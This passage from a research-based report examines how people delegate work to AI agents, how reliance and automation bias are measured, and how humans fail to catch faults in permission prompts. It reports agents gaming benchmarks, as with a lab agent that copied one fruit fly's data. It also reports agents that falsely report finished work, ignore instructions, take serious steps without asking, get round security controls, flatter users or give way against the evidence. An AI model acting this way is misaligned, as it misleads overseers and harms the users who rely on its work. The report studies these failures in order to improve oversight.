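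The shift did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed level or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these are short-term measures that don't capture security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so they regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

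When people do review AI-written code, it takes more of their attention than human-written code. At this company, pull requests with AI-written code drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, after adjusting for size. The number of rounds of revision did not change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code that people wrote. The results differ on rounds, but both indicate that saving time on writing code can mean more review work for somebody else.

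Volunteer projects may skip the review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who did not own any of the code. Projects approved AI-assisted contributions from people with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, which reverses the pattern for work done without AI. Some of these changes may have been too small to need much reading, so a missing review does not prove carelessness.

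### From written code to finished software

A doubling of pull requests does not show how much software was finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through three generations of tools: tools that suggested code as the developer typed, agents that worked alongside the developer, and agents that completed a task unattended. The first generation raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding the second brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%.

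Finished output rose much less. The number of projects that developers worked on went up by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions ready for use) by 30%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the unattended agents, because those agents cannot release software. The 30% is therefore better compared with the 140% for the first two generations, which is still much larger.

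Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. At a very high value, either will do. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that neither input can easily replace the other. Suppose code and human effort carry equal weight at one stage and start at the same level. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is proportional to (½·code⁻³ + ½·effort⁻³)^(−1/3). If the amount of code grew without limit and effort stayed the same, the first term would vanish and output would rise by only about 26%.

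The pattern fits the idea that people at later stages slow the whole process, but the data can't show which later stage is responsible. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers matched them with similar developers from a year earlier. In four app marketplaces, the number of new applications rose after mid-2025, but their total use did not. Low quality could explain that, and so could customers being slow to discover new products. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. That advice follows sensibly from the model, but the study didn't test it.

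### Engineering without the research

Agents can do even more of a job when the person only has to judge the result at the end. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried this with two papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave it each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and powerful computers for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded what the agent wrote.

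The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The agents didn't get stuck in errors that they couldn't resolve, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to.

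The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale. They thought that the agents had chosen their data badly and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent could request reviews of its drafts from a second AI, which never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again with a better design.

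Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own answers. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. For the agents they tested, the sensible division would have left judgement, the last of the human strengths on Fitts's list, to a researcher, who would decide which evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach. The agent would have built and run the experiments.

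### How people divide the work at present

Many users of coding agents already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

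This is a company's analysis of its own product, and the classifier that did the counting is also a language model. The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a person present, where users presumably decide less. It can also be hard to tell planning from execution. Whether the invoice program rounds tax on each line or on the total determines whether the invoices are right, even though it looks like a coding detail. A user who keeps most of the planning decisions can still hand over an important one without noticing.

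Users who know more about a task can hand over more of it. Claude took about five actions per instruction when the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve when it rated the user an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who can say exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even without programming experience. When they produced code, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, but expertise and success were both assessed from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

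The rise in delegated tasks from 27% to 39% during 2025, which Mittal and colleagues attribute to Claude Code, seems to describe the general chat service Claude.ai instead. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use its models, and concerns "directive" conversations, in which users hand Claude a complete task. Coding made up only 36% of the sample, which would be strange for a coding agent, and the data around the figure come from Claude.ai. In the next edition, from January 2026, however, Anthropic reported that conversations in which people learned, refined a piece of work or sought feedback had grown to just over half of those on Claude.ai. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude still mostly automated whole tasks.

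People may also use agents differently from how they would like to. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan surveyed attitudes to 100 tasks, from everyday chores to professional work. They asked about four things that might affect delegation: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk and the person's trust in AI to do it. Respondents seldom wanted AI to have full control and mostly preferred to lead with its help. Trust was the factor most closely related to how much they would delegate. These answers predate today's agents and concern imagined delegation, but they fit the pattern in Claude Code, where people keep the larger decisions. Trust is a poor guide on its own, since a person can trust an agent with a task whose failures would be serious and hard to spot.

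### What delegating costs

An invented example shows how those failures enter the decision. Suppose that a task takes a person 60 minutes, while checking an agent's version takes 10. The agent makes a serious fault one time in ten, and the check catches 60% of such faults. A fault that the person catches takes 30 minutes to put right. One that slips through costs the equivalent of 300 minutes in complaints and repairs. The expected cost of delegating is

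checking time + chance of a fault × (share caught × cost if caught + share missed × cost if missed)

which comes to 10 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 300) = 10 + 1.8 + 12 = 23.8 minutes. Delegating costs less than half as much as doing the task.

Now suppose that a missed fault wastes 2,000 minutes, perhaps because it affects every customer. The agent is as accurate as before, but delegating now takes 10 + 1.8 + 80 = 91.8 minutes, so the person would do better to do the task alone. The two options take the same time when a missed fault wastes 1,205 minutes.

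| Invented case | Expected cost of delegating, in minutes |
|---|---|
| A missed fault costs 300 | 23.8 |
| A missed fault costs 2,000 | 91.8 |
| The same, but the agent makes half as many faults | 50.9 |
| The same, but the check catches 80% of faults instead of 60% | 52.4 |
| The same, but the check catches only 30% | 150.9 |

At the higher level of harm, a better check is worth almost as much as an agent that makes half as many mistakes, because either change halves the number of faults that get through. A hurried check lets more faults through. If reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied caught fewer faults when they approved without comment, the company could have lost some of the value of better agents even if the agents' error rate stayed the same.

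Checking time also matters. In the first case, delegation would stop being worthwhile if the check took more than about 46 minutes. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the job themselves, so delegation wasn't worthwhile for that user even if no faults got through.

The comparison leaves out people's own mistakes. If a person working alone made the 2,000-minute fault just 2% of the time and never caught it, the task would take them an average of 60 + 40 = 100 minutes, and delegating would again take less time. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to write the request and any skill the person loses by no longer doing the task. Nobody knows the probabilities this exactly, and an average is a bad guide when one missed fault could ruin the firm. But making a rough estimate at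 least leads the person to ask how they would find out that the agent had gone wrong.

The owner of the invoice program could ask that about each part of the job. If the agent's edit crashes the program, the tests will show it within seconds, so the owner loses little by handing over the editing. But a wrong rounding rule might pass every test and put a small error on each invoice until an accountant or tax inspector noticed. The owner or the firm's bookkeeper can state the right rule in a sentence, so that decision is worth keeping with them, even if the agent would usually have guessed the rule correctly.

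## When is reliance on an agent too much, and why do people stop checking?

An owner who keeps the decision about rounding still has to accept or reject the rest of the agent's work. Over-reliance means accepting faulty work, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing work that was good enough. Suppose an agent completes 200 small tasks and gets 20 wrong. If the owner accepts 8 of the 20 faulty results, the over-reliance rate is 40%. If the owner rejects 9 of the 180 good ones, the under-reliance rate is 5%.

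The owner may not notice that anything is wrong, because 171 of the 179 accepted results are fine. The fault rate in accepted work is below 5% mostly because the agent is accurate, although it looks like the result of careful checking. With no checking at all, the rate would be only 10%.

### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish reliance, a behaviour, from trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but an operator may trust a system and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

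Lee and See describe cases of both too much and too little reliance on automation. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the automation can do. It also needs resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that people decide how much to trust each function separately. The owner of the invoice program might trust the agent about the right amount on average, but trust it equally to edit code and to know tax rules. If the agent is better at editing code, the owner would check the code too much and the tax rules too little.

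More trust usually goes with less checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who trusted an AI system more were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.425), while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow it.

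### Reliance on a single answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites a common definition, under which reliance is appropriate when people agree with an AI's correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that someone who agrees with correct advice may have known the answer already. In their method, each person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The researchers count only cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right.

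| First answer | AI's advice | The person follows the AI | The person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which the person kept the right answer. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both.

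Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 71.9% of the time. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced it, participants switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, but their resistance to incorrect advice did not change significantly. By this measure, people ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. But the researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, and participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Ignoring the AI was therefore a reasonable policy in that experiment, even though a case-by-case measure counts it as severe under-reliance.

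Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this difficulty by measuring the loss from each kind of error. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of all available information. A person can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases.

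Suppose an owner and an agent disagree on 100 repairs. The agent is right on 70 and the owner on the other 30, and a careful reader of the code could tell who is right each time. An owner who read that carefully would follow the agent 70 times and get all 100 repairs right. An owner who always followed the agent without reading the code would get 70 right, so careful reading could add up to 30 correct repairs.

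An owner who followed the agent 70 times but chose the occasions at random would get only 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 right. This owner has exactly the appropriate level of reliance and does worse than one who never reads the code. Guo and colleagues separate the two sources of loss as follows:

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at the person's reliance level) / value of careful reading

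discrimination loss = (best score at that reliance level − actual score) / value of careful reading

The random owner has a reliance loss of zero and a discrimination loss of 42/30, or 1.4. Another owner follows the agent 80 times, accepting all 70 of its correct repairs and 10 wrong ones, and gets 90 right. This owner over-relies, with a reliance loss of 10/30, or 0.33, but has no discrimination loss.

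The distinction between following an AI too often and following it on the wrong questions changes how to read earlier experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

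Their reanalysis of another hotel-review experiment also shows a weakness in how Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to outperform each of them alone. In that experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. A person could therefore have relied on the AI almost perfectly and still barely met the standard.

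### From one answer to a long run

All these measures need a question with a known answer and a person who answers it before seeing the AI's answer, then makes a single choice between the two. People who delegate a task to an agent rarely have a first answer, because they delegated to avoid working one out. If the owner of the invoice program accepts a wrong repair, there is no earlier answer to show whether the agent led the owner to abandon a better one.

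The owner also accepts many decisions at once, some of which may be right and others wrong. Accepting the repair means accepting the rounding rule, the change to the refund code and whatever else the agent did along the way, including things it left out of its report. The laboratory agent described by Passi and Singh used one fruit fly to represent the whole group. A researcher who accepted its number would have passed a test of single answers, but would have relied on the agent too much if they had also accepted its method.

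Decisions in a run also depend on one another. An early mistake about the tax rule can spoil every later step, whereas a mistake on one hotel review doesn't affect the next. The number of accepted errors would therefore be a poor measure of the harm. Rejections are also harder to count, because a user may undo part of the work, ask a question or change the goal halfway through.

Even an outside evaluator may struggle to tell when people were wrong to accept an agent's work. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 research systems they examined came with the execution traces or starting values for random processes that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Without these records, a reviewer can judge the final result but not most of the choices behind it.

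For a long run, then, a better test of over-reliance is whether the person checked the decisions that could do the most damage. An owner who reads every line of the log has still over-relied on the agent if they never confirm the tax rule. Confirming that rule with a bookkeeper may be enough, even if the owner skips the formatting changes.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. In the later post, Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

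The figure alone cannot support that conclusion. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are bad. Four very different reviewers would then produce almost the same approval rate:

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused, out of 20 | Good requests refused, out of 980 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches everything but is fussy | 20 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |
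| Refuses only good requests | 0 | 30 | 97% |

In general,

share refused = share bad × catch rate + share good × false-refusal rate

The approval rate gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Calculating the catch rate also requires knowing what share of requests are bad and how often the reviewer refuses good ones. If bad requests outnumber refusals, the equation does put an upper limit on the catch rate. For example, if 10% of requests were bad, someone who refused 3% of all requests could have caught at most three in ten of the bad ones. But Anthropic does not report what share of ordinary prompts should be refused.

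Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they give plans more thought, as Anthropic interprets it, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, because a safe plan may still not be what they want. Neither rate shows how many bad plans or commands users approve.

Users also change which requests they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. The approval rate leaves out everything these users no longer review. If they exempt mainly harmless commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, and users would have reason to refuse more of them.

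### Faults planted on purpose

To measure the catch rate, researchers have to plant faults and count how many people notice them. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no harmful effect if approved.

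Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, but it comes from a company making the case for its own automated reviewer. The testers' own codebases were not at risk, and they might have taken more care at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were plainly dangerous, so even more of them might have missed a subtler fault. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random who saw the commands early and who saw them late. If it did not, people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster from the start.

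Researchers also plant faults when they deliberately show people wrong AI advice in experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

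| Planted fault | Share of cases in which people caught it |
|---|---|
| A dangerous command among permission prompts (Anthropic) | 13.6% |
| Wrong AI advice, without explanations (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 40.0% |
| Wrong AI advice to someone who had first answered correctly, without explanations (Schemmer and colleagues) | 71.9% |
| An obstacle in the path of a semi-autonomous car (The Straits Times) | just over 70% |

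The tasks differ too much for a ranking to be very meaningful, but the range shows that no single catch rate describes people who supervise machines. A firm that wants to know how many faults its own reviewers catch would have to plant some in its own work.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so on such a warning. People's descriptions of how they would check a machine are therefore weak evidence of their actual behaviour.

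Following a wrong suggestion is an error of commission. The bias also produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not warn them about it. The owner of the invoice program would make an error of commission by adopting a wrong rounding rule the agent recommended, and an error of omission by assuming the agent had not changed the refund code because its report did not mention it. Errors of omission may be the greater danger with agents, since users never look at most of the steps in a long run.

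Complacency is a loss of attention to a system that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while they did other tasks by hand. Participants were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who supervise a system that rarely fails get little practice at catching failures and few reminders that they happen.

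Some decline in checking is sensible, however. In the previous section's invented example, a check took 10 minutes and caught 60% of faults. A caught fault took up 30 minutes and a missed one 300, so checking saved an average of 0.6 × (300 − 30) = 162 minutes per fault. The 10-minute check was therefore worthwhile if more than 10/162 of the results, or about one in 16, were faulty. If a missed fault took up 2,000 minutes, that threshold would fall to about one in 118.

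An owner who stops checking when faults become rarer than that is not over-relying. But the owner learns how often the agent fails mainly by checking its work. An owner who has stopped checking may not notice an increase in faults, for instance after giving the agent a different kind of task. The errors the owner still notices will tend to be obvious ones, such as crashes, and the owner may underestimate the rest.

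### Anchoring and cognitive surrender

Mitchell and colleagues explain that anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before reaching their own. An agent usually produces a plan or a finished repair before its user has considered the alternatives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also make people examine its reasoning less closely.

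The experimental evidence for anchoring is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best achievable score differed between the groups.

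In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school used the term "cognitive surrender" for a more extreme case, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own" (quoted in The Straits Times). They gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant, and secretly varied whether the assistant was right. Participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when the AI was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

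Surrender differs from ordinary over-reliance because the person has not formed a judgement of their own to abandon. The method that Schemmer and colleagues use would miss surrender, since it makes everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice. However, the puzzles were much shorter than an agent's run, and a person could have solved them alone with a little thought. When an agent works on unfamiliar code, forming an independent view may take so long that people deliberately skip it to save time.

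### Approval fatigue

Even people who distrust an agent can tire of supervising it. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when users answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue comes from the number of requests, whereas complacency comes from the system's good record. Fatigue could explain why the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, but so could complacency, since nearly every prompt they had seen was harmless.

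The person answering an agent's permission prompts is usually trying to finish something else. Each prompt interrupts that work, and a careful refusal delays it further. Users who write broad permission rules or switch prompts off avoid many interruptions a day, but they take on a risk that they may never see.

Because people tire, adding approval steps can make supervision worse. If a firm responds to an incident by requiring permission for twice as many actions, people get more chances to catch a fault but may miss a larger share of the faults. The testers' results suggest that the catch rate could fall by more than two-thirds, from 17% of dangerous commands over a short session to 5% late in a long one.

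### Substitutes for checking

People who cannot check all of an agent's work look for quicker signs that it is sound. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Neither is good evidence, because a language model can write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and readers can't know whether a cited source supports a claim unless someone reads it.

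Explanations can have the same effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews research in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong. In the terms used by Guo and colleagues, the explanations raised the level of reliance without clearly improving discrimination.

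In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, described by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers used technical shortcuts when they supervised coding agents. They treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They were also prone to over-rely on agents when working slightly outside their expertise, for example in a new programming language.

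Both shortcuts are sensible, but they can miss errors. A plan takes less time to read than a thousand lines of code, and a failed test is good evidence that something is wrong. But the invoice agent's plan did not mention refunds, and its tests might all have passed with the wrong rounding rule.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. This worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But plans that merely looked plausible easily led people to trust the agent when they should not have.

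That result makes it harder to interpret the difference between Claude Code's 39% rejection rate for plans and its 3% rate for single requests. People may well read plans more closely, and a plan is a good place to catch a misunderstanding about the goal. But a person who approves a convincing plan may then watch its execution less carefully, and the invoice agent changed the refund code during execution.

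### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Users who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping.

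Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may be better at recognising when that happens. On this view, experienced users supervise more efficiently because they focus on the moments that need attention and avoid the fatigue of constant prompts.

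The agent may do some of the supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A user who expects the agent to raise difficulties has less reason to watch every step. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and a user cannot tell from the questions it asks which others it should have asked.

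The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the interruptions less weight, interpreting the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from the change in settings. Users who review each action can object by refusing permission, but once they switch the prompts off they can object only by interrupting, so they would interrupt more often even if they had no more objections than before.

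The reasons for interrupting an agent don't reliably show how closely users check its work either. Anthropic used a language model to classify interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some of these interruptions reflect close attention to the agent's work, but a user who has read none of it can still notice that the agent has been running for too long.

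In its February post, Anthropic stresses that experienced users seem to monitor agents actively, while in its August post it stresses that users approve prompts by reflex. Both can be true, because a person might be bad at answering hundreds of prompts and good at watching a run. In both posts, Anthropic also favours letting agents act with fewer manual approvals, and it has taken its product in that direction. The planted-command test measured only people answering prompts, so it doesn't show whether experienced users watching a run would have caught more.

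Researchers could distinguish between the two interpretations by planting faults in runs that users have chosen not to approve step by step. If experienced users really monitor, they should interrupt far more often when a fault is present than when it is not. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turns contain a serious fault, and two users each interrupt 90 times, so both have an interruption rate of 9%. An attentive user might stop 18 of the faulty turns, while a user who interrupts for unrelated reasons would stop about two by chance.

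Researchers making this comparison should also follow the same people over time, or randomly assign them either to approve each action or to watch and interrupt. People who are still using Claude Code after 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up, and they may give the agent different work. Researchers would also need to record when each interruption came. In the present data, an interruption counts the same whether the owner stops the agent before it sends out the wrong invoices or an hour afterwards.

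## What goes wrong when an agent chooses its own method?

An owner can stop an agent in time only if they notice that something has gone wrong, and a bad method often can't be detected from the result. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory agent that copied one fruit fly's figures to stand in for the whole group, and it passed its benchmark because the result did not show the copying.

The benchmark checked only the output file. The agent's figures for average speed with the light on, average speed with it off, and the difference between the two had to be within a set tolerance of the correct values.

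Invented speeds for five flies show how this shortcut can get through:

| Fly | Speed, light off | Speed, light on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Average of all five | 9.2 | 13.0 | 3.8 |

If the check accepted any figure within 0.5 of the correct average, an agent that used only fly E would report 9, 13 and 4 and pass on all three. It would fail if it used only one of the other four flies. The check would pass fly E's numbers just as it would pass a proper analysis, because it compares only the reported figures with the correct averages.

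An agent that picked its fly at random would pass one time in five. It would pass on three separate groups of flies, with the same odds each time, once in 125 attempts. A check on the spread between flies would have caught the shortcut, because five copies of one fly show no spread. The spread also matters to biologists. In the invented data, fly B hardly responded to the light and fly C responded strongly, a difference that a biologist could not learn from fly E.

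### The failures that users report

To find a wider range of failures than one laboratory's case can show, Mittal and colleagues studied 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for agentic delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from what the user expected. The fruit-fly shortcut would fit this definition. The researchers excluded complaints about outages and about agents that couldn't do the job, such as one that tried and failed to solve a coding problem.

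The researchers drafted a list of categories by reading posts themselves. They then had a language model search samples of the posts for anything the list lacked, reviewed its suggestions by hand and added six categories. A classifier built on the same model labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 separate failures described in 4,367 posts, under 3% of the collection. The finished taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

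| Group | Share of reported failures | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting time or money (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected or agreed plan (11.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False reports of what the agent did (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%), taking a serious step without asking (4.2%) |
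| Social norms | 6.8% | Showing too much confidence (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | A single category: passing a check and missing its purpose |

Someone who read only the agent's final report would miss many of these failures. One user learned that an agent had not really updated one of 15 files, although it had reported the work as done. It had written the new function, but nothing in the program called it. Other failures are obvious, as when another user's agent apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself, without success.

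When Mittal and colleagues compared the classifier with human judgements on 95 posts, its labels were right about 95% of the time, but it found only about 66% of the failures that people found. The 66% may be too high, because they had picked 70 of the 95 posts from those the classifier had already flagged, so the sample could include few posts in which it had missed every failure.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of reports to 20.7%, while the share of reports about termination and resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks, which offer more opportunity for waste.

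Some of that rise occurs because the shares have to add up to 100%. In a set of 100 reports, for example, 31 might be about adherence and 29 about termination and resources. If 13 of the adherence complaints disappeared, adherence would fall to 21% of the remaining 87 reports, and termination and resources would rise to 33% with no new complaints. The increase on Reddit was about ten points over the period, more than double the four in this example, so runaway agents probably did become a bigger part of what users complained about. The figures don't show whether an agent became more likely to run away on any given run.

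### Serious failures are harder to notice

Posts on Reddit are a poor guide to how often each failure happens, since people write about what annoys or alarms them. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Each person read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories. For each one, they said whether they had encountered the failure and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

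| Failure | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Giving way to the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
| Running on without progress | 11 of 17 |
| Getting round a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check and missing its purpose | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 |

The ranking of the categories in the survey had almost no relation to their ranking on Reddit. Participants' unprompted recall was also a poor guide to what they had experienced. When they described a failure of their own before reading any scenarios, nobody mentioned flattery, yet 81% of those asked about it had experienced it. The survey also misses failures that users didn't notice. A user who never found out that an agent had switched off a test would have answered "no" to the fifth row of the table.

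Participants tended to rate the failures they judged more severe as harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues compared the categories' rankings by severity and by noticeability using a rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other and 0 when the two are unrelated. The correlation was −0.61. Getting round a security control had the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5, and was among the failures that participants expected to be hard to catch. Asking permission too often, which no user could overlook, had an average severity of only 1.93.

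The −0.61 correlation between severity and noticeability is based on what people expect. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. Few had seen an agent get round a security control, so most ratings for that category came from people imagining it, which would raise the severity ratings and lower the noticeability ratings. This may explain part of the correlation. The figure is still worrying for anyone who relies on users to catch the worst failures, because even these experienced users didn't expect to catch them.

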